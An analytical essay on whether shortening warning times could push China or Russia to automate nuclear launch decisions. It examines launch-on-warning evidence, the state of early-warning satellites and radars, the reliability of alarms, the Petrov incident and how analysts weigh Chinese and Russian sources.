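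Missile defence can make waiting riskier without shortening the warning time, because a state that waits until it is hit has fewer warheads left to get through. *Launch-On-Warning and China's Nuclear Posture*, a paper from the Institute of Chinese Studies in Delhi, lists missile defence, precision weapons and better surveillance as American advances that might lead China to launch on warning. China could instead build more missiles that would survive an attack. With 80 surviving warheads, for instance, it could wait and still get 40 past a defence able to stop 40.

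### China's preparations to launch on warning

The Pentagon calls China's version of launch on warning "early warning counterstrike", a translation of a term in Chinese military writing. In its latest report, it judges that China "probably made progress" towards this capability in 2024 and will keep refining it and training for it for the rest of the decade.

Cheng lists three Chinese satellites that analysts believe are meant to detect missile launches, although China describes them as communications satellites. The Pentagon thinks China probably added two more in 2024 and early 2025. Large ground-based radars, at sites from Xinjiang in the west to Heilongjiang in the north-east, can detect ballistic missiles thousands of kilometres away, and China could use them to check the satellites' warnings.

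China also has missiles it could launch quickly. The Pentagon says the Rocket Force has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with solid-fuel missiles. Unlike some liquid-fuel missiles, these need no fuelling before launch. In December 2024 the force fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as it would have to do to empty its silos under attack. Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the Pentagon had reported a similar test in September 2023.

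Another test is more ambiguous. In September 2024 China fired a missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. Cheng cites Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, who suggested that the launch may have simulated an early warning counterstrike. The Pentagon says China was probably practising a show of force it could use in wartime and checking that the missile worked at full range. A single missile fired on a date that Beijing had announced to several governments is weak evidence of a plan to launch many at a few minutes' notice.

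Chinese military texts have discussed launch on warning for more than a decade. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, says China can launch after confirming that an enemy has fired nuclear missiles and before they explode. Cheng found that the 2020 edition left this out but called for high alert and rapid response. She thinks the aim was a faster force without a commitment to launch before impact. A Washington Post investigation in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes textbooks, internal publications and scholars' articles that suggest missile brigades are moving to higher alert.

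Logan and Saunders (2025), in *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, conclude that China now has everything it needs for a rudimentary version of this posture, including warning systems and forces on alert. It is much less certain that China's leaders have decided to adopt it.

### Beijing's replies and the sceptics

Chinese officials have not acknowledged a policy of launch on warning. Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said in 2019 that it would violate China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and he called on every nuclear state to give up the policy. Military writers disagree. Cheng notes that the 2013 textbook treats launch on warning as compatible with the promise, presumably because the enemy would already have fired.

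China's replies to the Pentagon's reports have been broader. Wong's *Beijing takes aim at 'deceptive' Pentagon report on Chinese military* quotes a defence ministry spokesman as saying the 2024 edition had "misinterpreted China's defence policy". Asked in December 2025 about a draft of the next edition, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian said Washington was looking for pretexts to upgrade its own forces. He also repeated that China keeps a minimal arsenal for self-defence and won't strike first, as TASS reported in *US uses China as pretext to justify nuclear forces upgrade*. At least on the textbook's reading, China could keep both promises and still launch on warning.

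The government's arms-control white paper of November 2025 comes closer to the subject, saying that China is improving strategic early warning, command and control, rapid response and the survivability of its forces. Liang doesn't consider this confirmation of launch on warning, which is reasonable because a state also needs early warning to disperse its mobile missiles or get its leaders out of the capital. "Rapid response" is equally ambiguous. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) pointed out that it could mean retaliating quickly after absorbing an attack. Analysts believed at the time that China would wait days before retaliating, so it could have become much faster without launching on warning.

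The best reason for doubt is that most of China's warheads are probably not on missiles. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 600 warheads. They think that most are normally in storage and that perhaps 34 were on missiles in January, a figure they call considerably uncertain. The previous year's edition, *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), objected to the Pentagon's description of the warheads as "operational" for the same reason. If the estimate is right, at least two thirds of the 100 or more silos loaded with missiles could not launch a nuclear counterstrike within minutes on an ordinary day, because their missiles have no warheads.

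China could still mount the warheads on its missiles early in a crisis and adopt a launch-on-warning posture from then on. The risk of a mistaken launch would then be low in peacetime and highest in the weeks when both sides were most nervous. This would be consistent with both the Pentagon's evidence about silos and Kristensen's evidence about storage, so the two may disagree less than they appear to. Analysts separately dispute how far to trust the Pentagon on China.

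### The case that time pressure brings in machines

Time pressure could push Beijing or Moscow towards automation even if nobody there likes it, because satellites and radars produce more data than officers can sort in a few minutes. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* surveys Chinese experts who worry that this data could overwhelm commanders. Some of them want AI to screen the data, separate false warnings from real ones and draw up options for a response. China Brief concludes that preparing to launch on warning gives Beijing a stronger reason to use AI in this way.

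Each minute that software saves on other steps matters more to a leader when the missile's flight is shorter. Suppose software cuts those steps from the illustrative 8 minutes to 5. With a 30-minute flight, the leader's time rises from 22 minutes to 25, which hardly matters. With a 10-minute flight, it rises from 2 minutes to 5, which is two and a half times as long.

Some evidence suggests that the PLA values speed enough to give up safeguards. Richter and Tom report that a research director in the Rocket Force won praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. They also describe Chinese research on merging data from several sensors into one verdict. Merging the data would be faster than comparing separate reports from satellites and radars, but an officer might no longer be able to tell whether the two agreed. Richter and Tom infer that China probably has no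 firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. They admit that secrecy makes this hard to judge.

The last step in the argument is automation bias, which RSIS, a research school in Singapore, considers especially dangerous under crisis pressure. SIPRI adds that short flight times increase the pressure to retaliate against a perceived attack. On this view, a state can drift into something close to automated launch through a series of small time savings.

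Shorter warning times give states a strong reason to use computers for decision support, but a much weaker reason to automate launch. Replacing the leader with a computer saves only the time he would have had to decide. If he has two minutes and orders a launch within them, the missiles still leave in time, as they would have with a computer. Time pressure alone is a reason for a machine to give the order only if the other steps take longer than the whole flight, or if nobody can reach the leader before impact. On the figures in the table, even Putin's ten minutes leaves some time to decide, although a slow consultation could easily use it up.

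Richter and Tom worry about Chinese haste but think China is unlikely to have automated retaliation. They cite Xi's agreement with Biden and a 2021 article in the army's main newspaper that used Cold War false alarms to argue against automatic retaliation. The article does not bind the Central Military Commission, but it shows that a writer could criticise automatic retaliation there, which would be surprising if the leadership were committed to it.

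### Other ways to cope with a short deadline

A state that can strike back after an attack does not need to launch before the enemy's missiles land. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 missiles in silos, 40 on trucks and 24 on submarines at sea. A surprise attack destroys 95 in the silos and 30 on trucks but none on the submarines, which leaves 39. If the country's leaders think 20 would be enough to deter anyone, they can wait for proof that the attack was nuclear and find out who was responsible. If the enemy can also find the submarines and most of the trucks, waiting might leave only seven missiles, so the minutes of warning before impact matter much more.

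China is working on forces of this kind. It has road-mobile missiles and six missile submarines. On 6 July it fired a submarine missile more than 7,200 kilometres, its first test at full range. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues believe the missile was a JL-2. A missile with that range could not reach the continental United States from waters near China, but the Pentagon estimates that a longer-range missile has replaced the JL-2 on patrol.

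Chinese experts disagree about how safe these forces are from attack. China Brief describes one scholar's concern that China has fewer and worse-performing submarines than other nuclear powers, which matters more if underwater drones become able to track them. Other Chinese experts reply that nobody could deploy enough drones to search so much sea, and that mountains and caves protect missiles on land. Analysts who agree with the first scholar will expect Beijing to feel more pressure to launch its silo missiles early.

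Leaders can also authorise an officer in a protected command post to order retaliation if the capital is destroyed. That officer has no ten-minute deadline, because he can act after the warheads land. Cheng thinks Xi's distrust of the army would make him reluctant to grant such authority in advance. This is a real obstacle, although Xi could name a successor with a single phone call during a crisis. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a partly automated way to retaliate after the capital was destroyed.

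The software that Chinese experts want for warning data could help too, if leaders used the minutes it saved to think. Some American specialists expect the gain to disappear because everyone will speed up. Whether it does depends partly on how engineers design the system. Nazir and Imtiaz favour a rule they call "default-to-delay", under which a warning system slows down when it receives unexplained data. A three-minute check of this kind would fit easily into 22 minutes but not into 2, so the rule suits a state that has already decided it can wait.

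The American and Soviet record counts against the idea that short missile flight times force states to automate launch. American presidents have long faced Soviet and then Russian submarines whose missiles could arrive in perhaps 15 minutes, and Soviet leaders faced a similar threat from American submarines. Both governments automated their warning systems and made their missiles faster to launch. Neither is known to have removed the human from the launch decision, although Soviet engineers designed a way to do it. This record is the closest thing to a test of the idea, but it covers only two countries, both of which had large forces that could survive an attack.

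### Must the leaders launch before impact?

Analysts mostly agree that warning times are getting shorter. Singer, Lowther and McGiffin all accept that new weapons leave leaders less time, but only Lowther and McGiffin suggested an automatic system in response.

Analysts disagree more about whether a leader who has not launched before the missiles land has lost the ability to retaliate. If a leader accepts the usual American case for launching on warning, which War on the Rocks summarises, the missiles' flight time sets a hard deadline, and anything that saves a minute is attractive. A leader who rejects that case has as long as his surviving forces and communications would last, which might be days. China's leaders planned on this basis for decades. Princeton's programme estimates that keeping warheads in storage would have delayed any Chinese retaliation by hours or possibly days.

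A state can build the option to launch on warning without feeling bound to use it. Cheng points out that China could copy the American arrangement, in which the president may also wait until after incoming warheads explode before retaliating. The 2013 textbook permits waiting, since it says China "can" launch early when conditions allow and it is necessary. Russian doctrine likewise permits early launch without requiring it. But officers who drill for one response every month may find it hard to recommend another in a crisis, especially if their best missiles are in silos that the enemy has mapped.

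Exercises are better evidence of China's plans than satellites or radars, which would be useful whether China intended to launch before impact or wait until after it. The rapid launches of December 2024 look like practice for firing before impact. But Cheng also cites Tong Zhao's finding that Chinese missile exercises assume an enemy has already struck with nuclear weapons, and that crews train to launch amid radioactive contamination.

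## Could China and Russia build systems they would trust?

A leader with only minutes to judge an alarm might want help from software, but would have to trust it. Western analysts have found technical weaknesses in both countries, including gaps in Russia's satellite coverage, stalled Russian command software and a Chinese army with no recent war to learn from. Some conclude that a state that can't build reliable systems will keep automation out of its nuclear forces, while others fear that it will install unreliable systems.

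### Opposite conclusions from the same weakness

An analyst who expects restraint has to assume that leaders learn about a system's faults before they rely on it, hold it to a high standard and can do without it. Under these assumptions, if new warning software failed one test in 20, the engineers would report the failures, and the general staff would send the software back and keep its officers monitoring for attacks.

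A government could deploy a bad system if any one of those assumptions is wrong. Subordinates may hide failed tests, a real danger if loyalty counts for as much in Beijing as Tong Zhao believes. Or the leader may know the failure rate and still prefer the software to officers he trusts even less. A government with no other warning might still want a system that missed one attack in five.

Russia's conventional forces have shown both patterns. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a digital command system for front-line units that Russia reportedly used in a 2016 exercise and had put into production by 2018. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* cites field reports that the system had unreliable data links and little resistance to jamming. Russia did produce a bad system, but the war in Ukraine exposed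 the limits of such projects, and the army turned to smaller programs that worked better.

Russian commanders could learn from their software's failures because they used it against an enemy every day. A nuclear warning system may go decades without a real attack to detect, so a serious fault could remain until the system is needed.

### Simple rules and learning systems

Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger for Perimeter with 1980s electronics, so sanctions on advanced chips would not prevent Russia from building one today. Such a trigger is also fairly easy to test. A rule with four yes-or-no inputs has only 16 possible combinations, so engineers can try them all. But they can't test whether the rule is wise, because that depends on what a nuclear war would look like.

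Machine learning in early warning is harder because the software needs examples of launches and attacks to learn from. Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia's new satellites had tracked more than 150 launches of missiles and space rockets in three years, according to the Finnish news report *Venäjän ydinohjusten varoitusjärjestelmä kiertoradalla ei enää toimi* (Verkkouutiset). That may be enough to train a program to recognize a single launch. But nobody has recorded an attack by hundreds of missiles, with decoys in flight and half the sensors jammed or destroyed. Engineers can simulate one, but the program will then learn their guesses about how the enemy would attack.

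A learning system's reasoning would also be opaque, as Podvig warns in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Technical weakness is therefore a poor reason to doubt that China or Russia could automate a launch, but a much better reason to doubt that either could build a learning system for early warning that deserved its leaders' trust.

### Russia's satellites and radars

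Russia has had problems with its warning satellites for years. According to *EKS*, Hendrickx's history of the programme, the economic crisis of the 1990s prevented Russia from starting any new warning satellites until the turn of the century. The defence ministry awarded the contract in 2002. Russia had lost all its old satellites by February 2015, according to the *Blog archive* of Podvig's website, and launched the first of the new type, called Tundra, that November. The ministry had promised ten by 2018, and a commander later moved the date to 2024, but Russia has launched only six.

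Outsiders disagree about how many of the six satellites work. Podvig counted three in March 2025 (*Space segment of Russia's early-warning system*, 2025). That December, he suggested that only one might be left, because others had stopped making the regular orbit corrections he expected from a working satellite (*The space segment of the Russian early-warning system*, 2025).

Within days Podvig had doubts, which he explained in *Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet* (2026). The old Oko satellites had to keep to precise orbits because they spotted missiles against the background of space. Tundra satellites can apparently look straight down at the Earth, so they can drift more. Another satellite tracker, Scott Tilley, noticed that the four newest, including one Podvig had written off in March 2025, had all begun shifting west at about the same time, which looked more like a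 planned manoeuvre than four failures. He also picked up normal radio activity. Podvig conceded that he might have "jumped the gun", but he still thought the missing corrections were a bad sign.

The difference between one satellite and four matters because, according to Podvig's *Early warning* page, four should be able to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, although reliable detection would probably take ten. Russia rarely announces that a satellite has failed, so analysts have to rely on indirect signs, according to the Swedish defence research institute FOI, cited in Militarnyi's *Russia's Space Reconnaissance Capabilities*.

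Russia put more effort into its radars in the 2010s, and several new ones began duty in 2017. Their condition isn't fully clear either. For example, *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* (2026) notes that the latest public image of Olenegorsk, in the far north-west, dates from 2021 and shows a nearly finished new radar. Podvig does not know whether it is working or whether the old one beside it still is. Ukrainian drones have also struck the radar at Armavir, in the south. A commentator quoted by Charter97 claims that Russia can no longer track missiles from the eastern Mediterranean early in their flight, but he offers no evidence about the damage.

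Podvig considers the loss of satellites less serious for Russia than it would be for the United States, because Russia also has its ground stations. Verkkouutiset cites a Russian defence ministry source who said in 2015 that satellites detect a launch only minutes before the radars do. But a few more minutes would be valuable to a leader who has only ten. Poor satellites matter less if Russia plans to absorb an attack before retaliating, as Podvig says the Soviet Union planned to.

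Sergei Shoigu, then defence minister, called the satellite system a key part of developing Russia's nuclear deterrent, so the missed deadlines look like a failure to deliver rather than a lack of interest. The delays make it less plausible that Russia would let satellite data trigger a launch, but they also leave Russian officers with fewer ways to check a false alarm.

### Russia's attempt to digitise command

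Since the early 2000s, Russia has tried to build a single automated network linking sensors, commanders and weapons. It wrote technical standards, and in 2013 the defence ministry adopted Astra Linux, a Russian operating system, for its command systems. The complete network still does not exist. CSIS attributes this mainly to the way Russian institutions work. State research institutes built for the Soviet arms industry are slow at modern software, and they still survey users with paper questionnaires. Several organisations own pieces of the data, and nobody is clearly responsible for the whole.

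Russia has done better with narrow tools. A drone operator marks a target on screen in a program called Glaz, and a companion program, Groza, calculates how to aim the artillery. CSIS says this has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. Russian specialists rate their image-recognition AI at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but text-analysis software at only 1 to 3. The army has plenty of drone footage and finds out quickly whether a shell hit, whereas nuclear warning provides no such feedback.

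Sanctions make it harder for Russia to build hardware. Luzin's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, written around 2020, describes a shortage of Russian-made components, imported electronics that don't fit Russian standards, and suppliers that keep changing because of sanctions. More recently, UNN's *Russia launched 30 satellites for a Starlink analogue, but the launch failed* reported a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence, which is not a neutral source, that Russia's new communications satellites still depend on foreign parts. Software is easier to get. Russian developers adapt open-weight models, including French, Chinese and American ones, which anyone can download and modify. These work for sorting documents, but a general staff would have good reason to worry about using a foreign model in a nuclear command post.

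CSIS's findings concern conventional command and may be a poor guide to nuclear command. A battlefield network has to connect thousands of moving units under constant jamming, while a network for nuclear launch orders connects far fewer posts and changes slowly. CSIS also says the old institutes build missiles and other familiar equipment well, and an automatic trigger for command rockets is closer to that work than to a drone app. Russia's trouble with digital command is therefore weak evidence that it could not build an automated launch system.

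Luzin raises a different worry, about the people who would use the software. Distrust is widespread in the Russian army, and decisions tend to move up the chain of command. In autumn 2020, for example, the national command centre in Moscow directly managed the movement of peacekeepers from their base on the Volga to an airfield. Luzin expects some officers would follow a machine's recommendations to avoid blame, while others would ignore them because they thought its designers knew nothing about war. Officers' reliance on a system may therefore have little to do with how well it works.

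### China has the AI but not the wars

China has much stronger AI to draw on than Russia. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes the country's AI capabilities as world-class and its large language models as competitive with those of the United States. China's state arms companies have struggled to build AI software, so the army increasingly turns to commercial firms.

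The three researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compiled the 9,000 PLA procurement requests published in 2023 and 2024 that Singer cites. Among other things, the PLA wanted programs to combine data from different sensors, find submarines and predict political events. Most of the requests they reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Such projects make sense for trying out ideas, but they are poorly suited to establishing that a warning system almost never gives a false alarm.

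Singer's observation that no request concerned nuclear decisions is weak evidence here, because the collection contains no classified documents and the army would be very unlikely to advertise for a nuclear launch system to companies it had never worked with.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024) examined 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed obstacles to military AI. Several of their authors pointed out that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and had little combat data for training AI systems. Exercises are a weak substitute because they lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Some naval academy authors complained that the military still kept part of its data on paper. Others said that testers could never cover every situation an autonomous weapon might meet.

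A few of these concerns apply directly to nuclear forces. One article warned that AI would be risky in nuclear command or early warning because people can't easily explain its output. Other writers feared that biased algorithms could cause false alarms and misjudgements that threaten strategic stability.

The articles are limited as evidence, because many of their authors had no connection to the PLA and anyone who knew about secret programmes could not have published what they knew. Chinese AI has also improved a great deal since 2022. But better models don't create records of nuclear attacks, so the shortage of data remains. The remedies in the articles include simulated data and methods that learn from a few examples or carry over lessons from a similar problem. These could help a program recognise ships, since it can be checked against plenty of real ones, but nobody could check its recognition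 of nuclear attacks in this way.

Saalman also cites a more optimistic Chinese expert, a scholar at Dalian Maritime University who argued in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce the risk of misjudgement. He and the sceptics could both be right if AI improves the detection of launches but cannot reliably interpret an attack.

Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. This weakens the argument that doubts about reliability will hold Beijing back, because a commander who thinks little of his staff may accept a fairly unreliable program. But Bresnick has suggested that the PLA's centralised decision-making may make such software harder to use. He also notes that American export controls on chips have somewhat slowed China's work on high-end AI. Those controls affect large models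 far more than they would a simple launch rule.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even an excellent warning system can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a hypothetical system detects 99% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm on any day without an attack. It would give a false alarm about once every 27 years. How much to trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack was that day. The table counts what would happen over a million days of each kind.

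| | Ordinary days | Crisis days |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack on a given day | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Attacks in a million days | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attacks detected | about 1 | 990 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 100 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | about 1% | about 91% |

An alarm from the same equipment would be false 99 times in 100 on an ordinary day but real about nine times in ten in the crisis. An officer deciding whether to trust it therefore has to rely partly on a political judgement about the enemy, which no sensor can provide.

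That judgement can be badly wrong. If frightened leaders put the chance of attack at 1 in 1,000 and it is really 1 in 100,000, they will think an alarm is 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 9%. The system may also become less reliable in a crisis, because jamming, exercises and unusual flights can trigger false alarms. If the daily chance of a false alarm rises to 1 in 1,000, an alarm is only about 50% likely to be real, even if the chance of attack is 1 in 1,000.

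China is interested in software that predicts political events, so this problem is not limited to human judgement. If one program predicts that war is becoming likely and another reports missiles, leaders may treat each result as independent confirmation of the other, even though both programs could be reacting to the same exercise off Taiwan.

Engineers can raise the 1% chance that an alarm on an ordinary day is real. Improving detection from 99% to 99.9% hardly changes it, but cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to 9%. Adding a second, independent system that is just as good, and requiring both to agree, raises it to 99%, though the pair would miss about 2% of attacks. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms also sets off the second, perhaps because they share software, the chance is only about 9%.

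This is the best technical argument for keeping satellites and radars separate, and a reason to worry about a learning program that merges their data into a single assessment. It also shows that when Russia's satellites fail, it may have no way to confirm an attack that its radars detect.

### Petrov's alarm

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre of the Oko satellite system, near Moscow, when its alarm went off. The US National Park Service's short biography *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Relations with Washington were terrible, so the situation was closer to a crisis than to an ordinary day.

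*Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts how the satellites reported one American missile, then four more. Petrov's job was to alert his superiors, but he told them the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. According to Physics Today, he also doubted the satellites, while the more reliable ground radars showed nothing.

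Petrov's alarm showed only five missiles, and the invented crisis figures can illustrate how much that number could matter. In a million crisis days, the system gives 990 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 91% of alarms are real. Suppose only one real attack in 1,000 would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. About one real alarm and 50 false ones would then look like Petrov's, so the chance that such an alarm was real would be about 2%.

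A programmer could have written a rule to ignore small attacks, but it would also have ignored a few missiles aimed at the leadership in Moscow, which was what Soviet leaders feared. Petrov could weigh the small number of missiles reported against everything else he knew, including the quality of the software. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he was deputy head of the department responsible for Oko's algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting them. The Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Few duty officers would know a machine's faults that well, and an officer who had not worked on a learning system might not know where to look for them.

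The case also shows how both conclusions about technical weakness can be true of the same country. The Soviet Union installed an unreliable warning system but, by most accounts, refused to let a machine launch its missiles. A state may accept an error-prone warning system because people can still catch its mistakes, but this works only while those people are able and willing to reject its warnings.

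Analysts disagree about how close the world came to war. Bruce Blair thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack. In *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), Podvig argues that the popular story wrongly assumes the Soviet Union was ready to launch as soon as its warning system detected an attack. If he is right, Petrov's superiors would probably have waited. Petrov's judgement was still good, but it was not the only protection against a mistaken launch.

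### What tests, purchases and accidents would reveal

A clean test record would reassure people more than it should. If a system runs for N days without a false alarm, we can be 95% confident only that the daily chance of one is below about 3/N. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. Russia launched its first Tundra satellite about 4,000 days ago, so even a perfect record since then would show only that the daily chance is probably below about 1 in 1,300.

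Engineers can test new software faster by running years of stored sensor data through it, but nearly all of that data comes from peacetime. The most useful records would show how the system performed on tense days, how often its satellites and radars made the same mistake, and whether anyone reported the mistakes to the leadership. It would also help to have records of officers overruling the software and of what happened to those officers afterwards.

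Purchases are easier to observe, though they can mislead. If Russia completed its ten satellites, its warnings should become more reliable, but this could accompany either more automation or more confident human judgement. An order for a second warning system built by different engineers would be a good sign, because a government that pays for independent checks takes false alarms seriously. It would be a bad sign if a government ordered software to replace the officers who compare satellite and radar reports, even if the software worked very well.

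An accident would probably reveal the most, because leaders would have to respond to a fault they could no longer deny. After a false alarm, they could take the software out of service, add another independent check or give officers more time. Or they could instead fix only that fault, keep the incident secret and punish whoever reported it. An analyst who expects technical weakness to keep machines out of nuclear decisions should be much less confident after the second response.

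## Which sources does each side believe?

Careful foreign analysts can disagree about nuclear automation in China and Russia partly because they trust different sources. They seldom have direct evidence about nuclear command in either country, and they would probably never hear about a false alarm that Beijing or Moscow kept secret. They rely instead on military journals, conversations with scholars, US Defense Department reports, satellite images and the memories of former Soviet officers.

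Three of the most useful guides to this material came out in November 2023 from a European Leadership Network project with US State Department funding. Su and Yuan surveyed Chinese writing in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), and Oleg Shakirov surveyed Russian writing. In *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), Saltini drew on both surveys to compare the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

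| Source | Who relies on it | Why they value it | Which way it tends to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military journals and textbooks | Cheng and China Brief on China, the NATO Defense College on Russia | Officers and military engineers write much of it | Towards more decision support, but mixed on automated launch |
| Scholars in unofficial dialogues | Saltini | Analysts can ask questions | Towards a low estimate for automated launch |
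| US Defense Department reports | Liang on China's silos | They draw on secret intelligence | Towards launch on warning, with little on automated launch |
| Satellite images | Kristensen and colleagues on China, Podvig on Russia | Other people can check them | Towards faster Chinese forces, with nothing on who may launch |
| Former Soviet officers | Hoffman, Thompson, and Hines and colleagues | They built or ran the systems | Either way, depending on the officer |

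Singer and Chang, who disagree most, hardly use these sources. Singer relies mainly on how leaders behave, and Chang on a diplomatic refusal and Russia's Perimeter system. Better sources might not change either writer's mind, so the choice of source matters more for analysts whose views fall between theirs.

### One Chinese survey, two quotations

Su and Yuan, both of SIPRI, translated passages from dozens of Chinese articles and official papers on military AI. They report what seems to be a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should remain "auxiliary" in strategic command and that humans should keep final decision-making authority, however fast the technology develops.

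They also translate a very different passage, from a 2020 article by Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues in a Chinese missile journal. Wu and his colleagues say launchers with more autonomy are technically achievable and would improve the "autonomous strike capability of nuclear weapons". They see the main obstacles as the system's reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the military would trust it.

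An analyst who thinks automated launch very unlikely can quote only the consensus. Saltini, who worries more about decision support, repeats the consensus in her summary of Chinese views and leaves out the launchers. The sentence about launchers would give some support to Chang's prediction that China will automate launch, provided he left out the obstacles that follow it.

The evidence for the consensus is weaker than the word suggests. Su and Yuan's footnote for it cites a single article on "autonomous decision-making" in command, which the army's newspaper published in April 2019. Other articles in the survey support it. Long Kun and Xu Nengwu, for example, wrote in 2022 that nuclear powers should ban AI from nuclear command and make sure humans control every launch platform. But they were recommending a rule, which people often do because they fear governments won't otherwise follow it.

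The sentence about launchers is also weaker than it looks, because it concerns what engineers could build and doesn't make clear what the launcher would do by itself. A truck that drove itself between hiding places and one that could fire without orders would both have more autonomy than today's launchers, but only the second would be automated launch. Wu and his colleagues warn in the same article that people are unlikely to believe an instruction from an AI system that can't explain it.

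The obstacles they describe are still a reason for some concern. Singer's objection is political, so he expects it to last. Two of Wu's three obstacles, reliability and military trust, could shrink if a system performed well in exercises for ten years. Someone who thinks China's restraint is temporary could fairly quote the whole passage, including the obstacles, as evidence.

Su and Yuan take a position between those in the two quotations. They expect the PLA to put more AI into nuclear command, but also expect human control over nuclear use to remain a key consideration. They think the Party's control over the army can reduce some of the risks. They acknowledge that open sources are scarce and that some of what they set out to cover was "aspirational".

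### When a Western idea comes back from China

Chinese writers on AI in nuclear command mostly discuss other countries, especially the United States. Su and Yuan found that these writers are much less explicit about China's own plans, so an article in Chinese may contain very little information about China.

In June 2020, two PLA analysts, Wen Lihao and Long Kun, listed ways to use AI in the nuclear field, including better command networks, better tracking and guidance for missiles and air defences, and more autonomous nuclear delivery systems. Su and Yuan note that the two were following a 2019 article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* by James Johnson, a Western scholar.

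Wen and Long's Chinese article repeats Johnson's list of what AI could do to nuclear forces. A Western analyst might cite Johnson for the list, and then cite Wen and Long as independent proof that the PLA wants to do what is on it. This evidence is circular because it counts one Western idea twice. The article shows that two people in the PLA had read Johnson and thought his list worth passing on.

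In an example with invented figures, an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that China plans a particular use of AI in its nuclear forces. She then finds three Chinese articles describing that use, and judges each twice as likely to appear if the plan exists as if it doesn't.

- If the three are independent, each doubles the odds, from 1 to 9 at the start to 8 to 9 at the end. Her estimate rises to about 47%.
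- If all three copy one Chinese article, they are worth only one doubling, and her estimate rises to about 18%.
- If all three summarise a foreign article, and Chinese journals routinely publish such summaries whether or not there is a plan, her estimate should stay close to 10%.

Borrowed ideas still deserve some attention, because the PLA studies foreign armies partly to copy them. A 2022 Chinese article on the US Army's command software recommends learning from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Su and Yuan think such articles show what the PLA is likely to pay attention to. But someone can be interested in a subject without wanting the weapon. Long Kun relayed Johnson's list in 2020, and apparently the same Long Kun called for a ban two years later.

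Chinese writers can also borrow caution from Western ones. Richter and Tom cite a 2021 army newspaper article that mentions Cold War false alarms, which are a standard part of the Western case against automation. An analyst who gives Chinese enthusiasm less weight because it is borrowed should discount borrowed caution by about as much.

Writers can also count the Chinese "consensus" twice. Saltini describes it in nearly the same terms as Su and Yuan because she took it from their survey, which she credits. A later writer who cites both is citing a single assessment, supported by a footnote to one newspaper article.

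### Two Russian communities

Shakirov, who has worked at several Moscow think tanks, found that Russian writing on AI and nuclear forces comes from two communities that "only occasionally overlap". Officers and military engineers publish in military journals, where they treat early warning, command and maintenance largely as technical problems. Scholars of international relations publish in other journals and study the same problems in terms of diplomacy and politics.

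The military authors tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. In the European Leadership Network survey, Shakirov quotes Vasily Burenok, the head of a research institute, who considers AI one of the main directions of scientific and technological progress. Other authors want automated systems to help commanders make better decisions, because the data commanders need are so plentiful, varied and contradictory. Writers on strategic stability, whom Shakirov draws mostly from international-relations journals, tend to see AI as destabilising.

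A Western analyst who reads only the military journals could reasonably conclude that Russia wants to automate as much as it can, while one who reads only the international-relations journals could conclude that Russian experts mainly want to limit the danger. Both would have read their sources correctly but would have little reason to notice the other journals.

The division isn't perfect. Shakirov also quotes a description of a warning system in which radars and command posts detected a launch, but personnel analysed the missile's flight and made the final decision on whether the detection was valid. An analyst who expects Russia to keep people in charge could cite this description.

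The NATO Defense College gives Russian military articles considerable weight because senior people write them, which it argues shows how important the debate is for Russia's future operations. One set it has presented includes an article by the chief of the Russian Ground Forces and another by two retired colonels on AI and cyber weapons in strategic deterrence. The writers' seniority is a good reason to read the articles, although Russia may never build what they propose.

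Russia's long attempt to automate conventional command is a test of how well its military theory predicts practice. CSIS found that the army fighting in Ukraine uses AI selectively, wherever it helps on the battlefield, and isn't pursuing "conceptual completeness". The theorists were right that the army would move toward automation, but they expected far more of it than the army got. If nuclear forces are similar, Russian military journals would be a fair guide to what officers want but not to what has been deployed.

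Bendett uses a wider range of sources, including official statements, announcements and Russian-language media. He claims only that they offer a "glimpse" of Russian debates. Yet Fox News, reporting on his paper, said he considers integrating AI with nuclear command Russia's top priority. In the same paper, he remarks that Perimeter's survival implies a preference for semi-automatic systems. Someone who read only the Fox sentence would think Bendett far more worried about automated launch than his own words suggest.

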